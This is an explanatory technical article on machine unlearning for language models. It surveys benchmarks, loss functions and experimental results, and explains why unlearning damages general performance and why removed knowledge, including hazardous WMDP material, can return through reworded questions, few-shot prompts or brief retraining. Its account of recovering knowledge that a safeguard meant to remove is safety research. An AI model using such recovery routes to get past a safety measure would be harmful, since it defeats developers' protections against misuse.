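# Why unlearning methods for language models damage general performance and fail on reworded questions

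## What is unlearning, and what are its two common failures?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain parts of its training data. Researchers first studied it in simple classifiers, but much of the work now concerns large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and answer questions by predicting one token after another. What a language model learns from an article is spread across billions of numerical parameters and mixed with what it learned from everything else, so an engineer can't look up the article and delete it. Most unlearning methods therefore briefly train the model further to undo the effect of the chosen texts while preserving what it learned from the rest.

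One reason to want unlearning is legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data under certain conditions. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who might use such a right, a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article who would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Copyright holders have a similar complaint. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

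Hazardous knowledge is a different case because nobody owns it, and developers themselves want it removed because they worry about misuse. They usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is safer than one that declines to share it, since a user who gets past the refusal still can't get the knowledge from the model. This argument holds only if the knowledge is gone, and much of the research on unlearning has been about whether it is.

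The surest way to make a model forget some texts is to delete them from the training data and retrain from scratch. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) explains that this costs far too much for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Earlier researchers looked for cheaper ways to remove data exactly. In one scheme, SISA training, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and after a deletion request retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the item. But the developer has to set this up before training, so it cannot be used on an existing model. Requests also keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks for erasure under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days for each request, so it cannot wait and handle the two together. Approximate unlearning is attractive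 here because it costs very little compared with retraining.

### The standard of success

The *forget set* holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* holds data that the model should still handle well. Many methods train on the retain set during unlearning to preserve that performance, and evaluators test on it afterwards. The *retrained reference model* is trained without the forget set and is the standard for perfect unlearning.

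Ren and colleagues put this formally. Let $p_0$ be the distribution over outputs of the original model, $p^*$ that of the retrained reference model, and $p_u$ that of the model after unlearning. The task is then to find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the chosen method can reach. Two demands follow from the formula. The unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set, and on every other input it should answer as well as before. The usual name for performance on everything outside the forget set is *utility*.

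The formula also implies that the lowest possible score on the forget set is the wrong target. In an experiment with news articles, Lee and colleagues asked models questions about the articles and scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The original model scored 63.9 out of 100. The retrained reference model, which had never seen the articles, still scored 33.1, because some answers can be guessed and some words overlap by chance. A model that scores 0 does far worse than one that never saw the articles, a fault known as over-unlearning. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It lowered the forget-set score to 0, but it also lowered the retain-set score from 55.2 to 0.

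That is an extreme case of failing to keep the rest. In milder cases, the model loses some particular knowledge that the reference model would have kept (*collateral forgetting*) or gets somewhat worse at everything. In the most severe cases, it produces nonsense, which is usually called *collapse*. The other common failure concerns removal. The model stops giving the answer when the question is worded as it was during unlearning, but gives it again when the question is reworded. This is called *paraphrase fragility*. Maini and colleagues raised the possibility early on that an unlearning method might change the model's output only for queries close to a particular one, so that the knowledge would only appear to be forgotten.

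The two demands can also conflict for reasons unrelated to the method's quality. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that evaluations rely on an unstated assumption that the forget set and the retain set are independent. If their content overlaps, unlearning the forget set may damage performance on the retain set, and training on the retain set may teach the model the forget set again. Some apparent failures may therefore come from how the data was divided between the two sets.

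### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, which *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most cited and most used in the field.

TOFU, the "Task of Fictitious Unlearning", uses 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent their birthplaces, prizes, parents' professions and book titles, and write 20 questions and answers about each author. They then taught these facts to existing models by *fine-tuning*, a short round of training that follows the long, general *pretraining* from which a language model gets most of its knowledge. Meta's Llama-2-7B learned the facts well, and its ROUGE score on the questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts came from one known source, researchers can make a proper reference model with little compute by fine-tuning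 the same base model on only the remaining authors.

TOFU measures damage at increasing distances from the target, with questions about the other invented authors, real authors, and the world in general. All four methods that Maini and colleagues tried lowered utility. In one run they examined closely, performance fell most sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. Other runs ended worse. When asked what was next in the career of Raven Marais, an invented author from the forget set, one unlearned model began a plausible sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

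MUSE uses real text, and far more of it. One half consists of BBC news articles and the other of the Harry Potter novels. Here too the model learns the material by fine-tuning, starting from a base model that had not seen it before. The articles date from after August 2023, later than the release of Llama-2, and the model for the books had no Harry Potter novels in its pretraining data. MUSE has six criteria. An unlearned model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or show any statistical sign that the text was ever in its training data. It should also keep its utility, even when the forget set is large and when requests arrive one after another.

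In the books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopedia about them. Lee and colleagues chose these pages to represent related knowledge that a model should keep, which is a realistic goal. But the two sets clearly overlap in the way described above, because the encyclopedia includes much of what happens in the novels.

WMDP, the "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover topics closely related to dangerous knowledge without including that knowledge, and Li and colleagues removed those that specialists flagged as sensitive. The model already has the tested knowledge from pretraining, so no one has to teach it first. The unlearning method has to remove this knowledge using a forget set of related documents,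 without training on the questions themselves. It succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while general ability stays the same.

Li and colleagues measured general ability with two tests that recur throughout this literature. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, also with four options, that covers 57 subjects from law to anatomy. MT-Bench consists of short conversations, and a strong language model grades the replies from 1 to 10. They first reported results for CUT, a forerunner of their method RMU. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, but overall MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy dropped a great deal, however, on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are close to the material being unlearned. *Disentangling Forgetting from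 Utility* (November 2026) still tests a new method on WMDP and MMLU with Zephyr-7B.

The most important difference between the benchmarks is where the model learned the knowledge to be removed. TOFU and MUSE add it through fine-tuning, while WMDP targets knowledge from pretraining. *PreUnlearn* (2026) calls these approaches "fine-tuning-then-unlearning" and "direct unlearning". With fine-tuning, experimenters know exactly what the model learned and when, and they can build the reference model. WMDP has no reference model because making one would require finding every relevant passage in the pretraining data and repeating the pretraining without it. But real requests will often concern knowledge from pretraining, and *PULSE* (2025) criticizes TOFU and MUSE for not testing this case.

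There is now some direct evidence that the objection matters. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in models that handle images as well as text. The experiment matched real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, used fine-tuning to teach the models the invented ones, and tracked performance on the forget set during unlearning. Performance collapsed much more quickly on fine-tuned knowledge than on pretrained knowledge. The paper's explanation is that newly added facts are fairly isolated, so reversing the fine-tuning removes them, whereas pretrained facts are tangled up with other things the model needs. The size of the gap may well differ in text-only models. Still, a good result on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove something a model learned in pretraining.

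### Both failures in one experiment

In an often-cited 2024 study, Doshi and Stickland measured both the damage unlearning does to general performance and its failures on reworded questions. The models and methods they tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what newer methods can do. The study is still a good introduction to the two failures, partly because its most striking figures are easy to misread.

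The experiments applied two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, to a Llama model and Zephyr. LLMU is a variant of gradient ascent. RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-set text. The methods were used to remove two kinds of knowledge, the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests and ordinary biology. The biology experiments used a new dataset made for the study, with biology texts as the forget set and texts on history, physics and philosophy as the retain set. MMLU has ten subjects in biology and medicine, from nutrition to medical genetics, which can test whether the model has forgotten the biology.

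Both methods damaged the models, and LLMU generally did more harm. After LLMU removed the WMDP material from Llama, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model's margin over chance shrank by about a third, from roughly 40 points to 26. Only a few of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to biosecurity or hacking, so the loss must extend to unrelated subjects. The quality of ordinary conversation also suffered, with the MT-Bench score falling from 8.07 to 5.17.

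The biology experiment on Zephyr produced the most dramatic number in the study. It is a *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms, and takes the exponential of the result:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

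A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Zephyr's perplexity was 7.90 before unlearning. RMU raised it to 10.3, a modest deterioration, whereas LLMU raised it to 2.13 billion.

Zephyr has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. To reach 2.13 billion, a model must give the correct next token a probability tens of thousands of times smaller than blind guessing would. Unlearning has made the model confidently wrong, as one might expect from a method that rewards wrong predictions and has no built-in limit on how wrong they can get. Above 32,000 the exact value hardly matters, since a perplexity of two million would also mean that the model can no longer predict ordinary text.

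To test whether the knowledge had been removed, Doshi and Stickland gave the unlearned models the multiple-choice questions again, in some runs putting five solved questions from unrelated subjects in front and in others rewording the question without changing its meaning. In the largest cases, accuracy rose more than tenfold. Dorna and colleagues cite this increase as a sign that the forgetting may be superficial.

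The knowledge may still be in the model, but the relative rise in accuracy is poor evidence for it. The largest rise that Doshi and Stickland report is 1750%, to an accuracy of 17.8%, which implies a starting accuracy just below 1%. Both figures are below the 25% that a person with no knowledge of biology would get by picking letters at random on a four-option test. A model that had only forgotten the answers would therefore score higher than 1%. A model that scores 1% or 3% has mostly stopped answering. It produces gibberish or other text from which no choice of letter can be read, and the scoring counts this as a mistake. When rewording lifts such a model from 1% to 17.8%, the change could be largely that it has started to pick letters again.

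This is why the paper also reports accuracy on answered questions only, leaving out those on which the model made no valid choice. Suppose two models each make a valid choice on 40 of 1,000 questions. If one gets 10 of the 40 right, its overall accuracy is 1% and its accuracy on answered questions is 25%, so it is guessing. If the other gets 30 right, its overall accuracy is still only 3%, but its accuracy on answered questions is 75%, so it still has much of the knowledge.

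Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead. With 40 answers, the margin of error is large, and the questions a damaged model still answers may be the easy ones, which would make its accuracy look too high. Neither this measure nor overall accuracy is enough alone. A rise in overall accuracy is good evidence that knowledge survived if the final accuracy is clearly above 25%. If it is below 25%, we also need to know how often the model answered.

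Doshi and Stickland also trained the unlearned models briefly on data unrelated to the forgotten subject, and the models' performance on that subject returned almost to its level before unlearning. The unrelated data could not have taught them the answers, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the parameters, where unlearning had made it hard to access.

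## How do the common methods make a model forget?

Nearly all the common methods are short extra rounds of training, and they differ mainly in their *loss*, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The loss usually has one part for the forget set and another for the retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general form as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

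Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, $D_f$ for the forget set, $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model no longer gives the answers in the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model still gives the answers in the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

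One question from TOFU (Maini et al.), used as an example throughout, asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The answer given in the dataset is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Suppose she is in the forget set. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability the model assigns to this whole answer during unlearning, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the same probability under the original model.

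### Methods that act on output probabilities

Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the correct answer more likely. Gradient ascent (GA) drops the minus sign:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each step now lowers the probability of every token in the answer about Carmen, so "writes in the genre of" becomes less likely along with "Historical Fiction". The loss also has no minimum. The logarithm is about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps falling for as long as training continues. The formula doesn't specify a replacement answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the lost probability must go to other tokens, but the loss is the same whether it goes to "Romance", blank space or gibberish. GA has no retain term, so nothing protects the rest of the model's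 knowledge.

GradDiff adds one:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = L_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is ordinary training on the retain set, so the model trains on questions about the other invented authors while it forgets Carmen's genre. Maini and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and drew one retain example at random for each forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set.

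Another variant protects the retain set by holding the model's outputs near those of the original model. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary is $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, and which is zero when the two are identical:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)\right].$$

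Here $s$ is a text from the retain set, $|s|$ is its length in tokens, and $s_{<i}$ is the part before position $i$. GradDiff's retain term raises the probability of only the token that came next. The KL term preserves the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next, so it preserves more of the original model's behavior on those texts.

LLMU, from Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, combines three losses:

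$$L_{\text{LLMU}} = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{fgt}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{rdn}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{nor}}.$$

The three $\epsilon$'s are weights. $L_{\text{fgt}}$ is gradient ascent, and $L_{\text{nor}}$ is a KL term on "normal" data, which serves as the retain set. The new term, $L_{\text{rdn}}$, trains the model to respond to a forget-set question with the answer to an unrelated one. For example, the model might learn to answer a question about Carmen's genre with a sentence about rainfall in Peru. The reply is irrelevant but grammatical, and Yao and colleagues think that training on grammatical sentences helps the model stay coherent.

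Their goal was looser than matching a retrained reference model, since they counted any output, even nonsense, as a success if it differed enough from the unwanted one. When they unlearned a Harry Potter novel from Llama 2, the share of prompts that drew out text resembling the book fell from 81% to 1% or less. But the completions were mostly one character repeated, which is over-unlearning by the standard of the retrained reference model.

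### Methods that act on preferred answers

Another approach is to give the model a replacement answer. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and trained on these pairs together with the retain set:

$$L_{\text{idk}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

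where $y_{\text{idk}}$ is the refusal. Training on refusals pushes the model towards a definite and fluent reply, but it lowers the probability of the old answer only indirectly. The refusal competes with that answer at the first token, where the model must now start with "I" and not with "Carmen". The loss has no term for what the model would write after "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", so the association with historical fiction may survive almost intact.

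A comparison by Dorna and colleagues on TOFU fits this account. They combined four measures of remaining knowledge into a score that is 0 for the original model and higher when less knowledge is left. The retrained reference model scored 0.31, while refusal training scored only 0.08.

Developers can also push the old answer down explicitly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In unlearning, the refusal is the preferred answer and the forget-set answer $y$ is the rejected one:

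$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{p_0(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model gives the refusal more probability, and "Historical Fiction" less, relative to the original model. Maini and colleagues found this objective unstable and hard to optimize. Dorna and colleagues got it to work on TOFU after adding a retain term and tuning the settings, and their score for removed knowledge rose from 0.08 to 0.56.

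Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, left out the preferred answer, which gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Like GA, NPO lowers the probability of the stored answer and names no replacement. But its loss cannot fall below zero, and its push weakens as the answer fades. The gradient (the direction and size of each training step) is that of GA multiplied by a weight for each example:

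$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

At the start, $r=1$ and $w=1$, so the first step is the same as in GA. Training can cut the probability of a 15-token answer to a ten-billionth of its original value by reducing each token's probability to about a fifth. At that point, with $\beta=0.5$, $w$ is about 0.00002 and NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability, but with $\beta=0.1$, $w$ is still 0.18. NPO turns into GA as $\beta$ approaches zero, so testing NPO with a very small $\beta$ is close to testing GA.

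In practice, researchers usually add a retain term. Zhang and colleagues found that with this term, the model tended to answer forget-set questions in normal sentences that contained wrong facts. For example, it could wrongly say, in a fluent sentence, that Carmen's genre is romance.

SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues proposed, removes the comparison with the original model. (Papers on these methods call the original model the "reference model", which is not the retrained reference model.) The forget loss is

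$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is a margin, usually 0. A larger margin demands stronger suppression.

The change matters because NPO's weight depends only on how far an answer has fallen since the start. NPO begins with the same weight for an answer that the model knows by heart as for one that it barely knows. SimNPO's weight depends on how likely the answer is now. With $\gamma=0$ the weight is

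$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}},\qquad q=p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $q$ is a typical probability per token. Take $\beta=3.5$, one of the values that Dorna and colleagues tried. If the model gives each token of Carmen's answer a probability of 0.99, the second factor is 0.98. If it gives each token only 0.1, the factor is 0.0006 and the example has almost no effect. The division by $|y|$ also weakens the push on long answers, which Fan and colleagues expected to be easier to unlearn.

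### Methods that change activations or weights

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers altogether and trains on the activations at one chosen layer:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

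Here $x$ is a text, $h_\theta(x)$ are the activations of its tokens at that layer, and $h_0(x)$ are those of the original model. The formula averages the squared distances over the tokens. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The *steering coefficient* $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Li and colleagues had already used this two-part design, with the same kind of retain term, in RMU's forerunner CUT.

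When the model processes text about Carmen, its activations at the chosen layer move towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and the later layers receive a signal unrelated to her. RMU doesn't specify which answer should become less likely or which should replace it. It can also leave most of the model's parameters unchanged. Dorna and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever the later layers contributed to the answer was still there.

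RMU depends heavily on $c$. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that RMU works when $c$ is larger than the usual length of the activation vectors for forget-set text. A value that suits one layer may be too small for another, so the paper proposes Adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the vectors' length in the original model.

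Task-vector subtraction changes the weights by simple arithmetic. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. The experimenter first trains the model further *on* the forget set, until it knows the material too well. The difference between the new parameters $\theta_{\text{over}}$ and the original ones $\theta_0$ is the task vector, and subtracting it should move the model the opposite way:

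$$\theta_u = \theta_0 - \kappa\,(\theta_{\text{over}}-\theta_0).$$

To make the model forget Carmen, one trains it on her biography, records how much each parameter changed, and subtracts that change from the original model, scaled by a coefficient $\kappa$. This method doesn't specify a replacement answer or use a retain set. It limits the damage only if the parameters that changed have little effect on anything else.

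*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that subtraction cut the share of GPT-2 Large's output that was toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in predicting ordinary text. Subtraction worked much less well on particular texts. In the MUSE experiments of Fan and colleagues, the score for reproducing news articles word for word rose from 58.29 to 77.42, and the score for the Harry Potter novels barely moved, from 99.56 to 99.31. The method seems better at reducing a broad behavior, such as using a certain tone, than at removing a memorized passage. The coefficient may matter too, since *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the benefits of tuning it for each task.

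### The settings that decide the outcome

The loss determines only the direction of training. How much the model changes depends on the *learning rate*, which scales each step, and on the number of steps. Researchers try wide ranges of both. For GA, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and from 2 to 20 passes through the data. Measured by learning rate times number of passes, the most aggressive run applies a hundred times as much training as the mildest.

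It is hard to know when to stop GA, and the advice conflicts. Yao and colleagues found that a small model, OPT-1.3B, still gave unwanted replies after about 200 batches, although its loss on the forget set had risen to around 60. The replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches. They recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss rises sharply. On TOFU, with two authors to forget, Zhang and colleagues found that GA came closest to the retrained reference model at the sixth training step and then quickly got worse. They advise stopping early but found no pattern in the best stopping point.

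The two recommendations follow from different goals: more training is safer if blank output counts as success, but it overshoots if the model should resemble one that never saw the data. A mixed loss can complicate the choice. With GradDiff and refusal training, Maini and colleagues saw utility fall sharply while forgetting improved, after which utility slowly recovered and the forgetting partly wore off. Experimenters who stop such a run at different points will therefore report different results for the same method.

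The retain weight affects how closely the unlearned model resembles a retrained one, as well as the balance between forgetting and utility. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, raising the weight from 0 to 5 increased utility throughout, but resemblance to the retrained reference model peaked at a weight of 2. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, which together produce the answers of a model never trained on those authors. The best weight also depends on how many authors the model must forget. They used 5 for half of them and 12 for 90%.

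The choice of retain data may matter more than the amount. *RA$^2$* (2026) tested a newer method with 500 retain texts and with only 25, repeating the smaller set to keep the total amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.56% with 500 texts and 56.03% with 25, and the sizes in between showed no steady trend. The format of the retain data seems to matter. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain data is, say, book text, the model can learn to react to the format alone. It then stops answering questions of any kind, without really unlearning the topic. They recommend using the same format for both sets.

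The damage also depends on which facts are in the forget set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that including facts the model hardly knows can still cause large gradients and needlessly damage performance on the retain set. If the model never learned Carmen's genre properly, unlearning it achieves little, but GA will change the weights just as much.

RMU has its own settings to tune. The search in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) covered layers 5 to 7, steering coefficients from 5 to 500, retain weights from 100 to 10,000, and 50 or 100 steps. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also tunes which layers to update separately from the layer where it computes the loss, so the change can be local or spread out. These searches take a lot of compute, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) examines whether developers need to repeat them.

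### Why papers report opposite results for the same method

Papers sometimes use the same name for different versions of a method. Fan and colleagues define SimNPO as their forget loss plus a retain term, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the forget loss alone. Doshi and Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), the study of both failures described earlier, left the random answers out of LLMU, which reduces it to GA with a KL penalty. Dorna and colleagues note that the NPO implementations for TOFU and MUSE use different formulas. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature* added a weight between the forget and retain losses to every method, including those that originally had none.

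In other cases the loss is the same but the tests differ. Dorna and colleagues found that SimNPO kept all of the original model's utility on TOFU. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) calls its utility "starkly degraded" even with a retain term, and points out that nothing in SimNPO's forget loss keeps it near the original model. In Fan and colleagues' own paper, SimNPO kept 94% of the original utility score on TOFU (0.58 of 0.62), but only 73% of the retain-set score on MUSE's news articles (39.65 of 54.31). Both papers can therefore be right, because a method can appear harmless on invented authors but damaging on real text.

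Results for NPO also vary between papers. In the experiments of Dorna and colleagues, it kept 99% of the model's original utility. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), with a learning rate of 0.00003, it cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 39.6% to 1.0%. That learning rate is not unusually high, and Dorna and colleagues tried some higher ones. But they kept the best of 27 trials for each method, and their utility score covers authors, world facts and fluency, not arithmetic. The choice of test also matters within *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, where accuracy on common-sense questions fell much less, from 73.1% to 62.2%.

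Changing how scores are combined can reverse a ranking of the same models. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by an average of forgetting, utility and privacy. They measured privacy by how closely a model resembled the retrained reference model on tests for traces of the forget set. GradDiff came last, but when they left privacy out, it came first because it suppresses the forget set so strongly. A claim that one method beats another means little without the exact loss, the search over settings and the rule for choosing the winner.

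### Fixed wordings and limited protection

Nearly all these methods train on a fixed collection of texts. The losses that act on answers use one wording of Carmen's question and one wording of her answer. TOFU also has a paraphrase of that answer, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", but uses it only for evaluation, so no term in GA, NPO or SimNPO directly lowers its probability. Some of the probability taken from the original sentence may even move to the paraphrase. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) finds that NPO-type training shifts probability to related wordings, so a model can score near zero on the stored answer and still give the same information in other words. RMU does not depend on a particular answer, but it also learns from the forget-set texts it receives.

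The retain terms are just as limited, because they preserve answers, output probabilities or activations only on the texts in the retain set. If those texts are all about other invented authors, the loss does not change when the model gets worse at arithmetic or forgets a real historical novelist.

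## Why do these methods damage the rest of the model?

Gradient ascent does much of its damage after the model has already stopped giving the answer, because every further step pushes at full strength. A single prediction is enough to show why. To choose the next token, a language model computes a score $z_v$, called a *logit*, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

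$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose Carmen Montenegro is in the forget set and the model has reached "writes in the genre of". The target token $y$ is "Historical", and GA minimizes $\log p_y$. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the target's own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to any other, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,p_v\quad (v\neq y).$$

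When the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.99, a GA step lowers the answer's logit by only $0.01\eta$. The step lowers it by $0.5\eta$ at a probability of 0.5, and by $0.999\eta$ at 0.001. GA's steps therefore grow as the answer becomes less likely, and approach their full size when its probability is near zero. Ordinary training follows the same formula with the signs reversed. It raises the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, so its steps shrink towards zero on their own as the model learns the answer.

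In this calculation, the logits can change without affecting other answers. In a real model, each step changes parameters that the model also uses to answer other questions, so further steps keep altering those answers even when they make no more progress on Carmen.

The formula also shows where the lost probability goes. The logit of every other token rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the likeliest tokens gain most. If "Romance" has a probability of 0.6 and "Mystery" 0.2, the logit of "Romance" rises three times as fast, and "Romance" eventually takes nearly all the probability. This may be one reason damaged models repeat a single word. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, define collapse as a state in which the model gives one token almost all the probability in almost every context.

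In the same paper, Huang and colleagues compared ascent with descent by training on TOFU's forget and retain sets together and changing only the sign of the forget loss. At every weight they tried, ascent lowered utility more than descent and moved the model further from the original. The comparison somewhat favors descent, since the model had already learned the forget set and descent had little left to change.

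Better evidence comes from making the push fade as a token becomes less likely. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from the identity $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$ and blame the factor $1/p$, which grows as the token's probability $p$ falls. This factor alone does not make the steps explode, because under softmax $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. But it cancels that shrinking, so the steps stay about the same size. Wang and colleagues made them fade by multiplying each token's loss by $p^\alpha$, for a positive constant $\alpha$. They then had Llama-2-7B forget ten of the fictional authors in TOFU, using a KL retain term throughout. Plain GA reduced the utility score from 0.63 to 0, while the weighted version left it at 0.64.

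The push that doesn't fade seems to explain the collapse, but not all the damage. Wang and colleagues also scored how much of the retain set remained in the model's parameters, and this score fell from 0.83 to 0.47 even with the weighted version.

### Why NPO drifts more slowly

NPO's weight makes the push fade, and it follows directly from the loss. For one example the loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is again the answer's probability relative to the original model, and its gradient is

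$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}\,\nabla r}{1+r^\beta}=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\cdot\frac{\nabla r}{r}=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The last step holds because $p_0$ is fixed, so $\nabla r/r$ is the gradient of $\log p_\theta$. The full expression is therefore GA's gradient times the weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls slowly as $r$ shrinks and is still about 0.67 at $r=0.001$.

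The effect over many steps is larger than this suggests. Suppose that each GA step lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability by 1, and let $s$ be the total fall after $t$ steps. Under GA, $s=t$. Under NPO the speed is $2/(1+e^{\beta s})$, and treating the steps as continuous gives

$$e^{\beta s}+\beta s-1=2\beta t.$$

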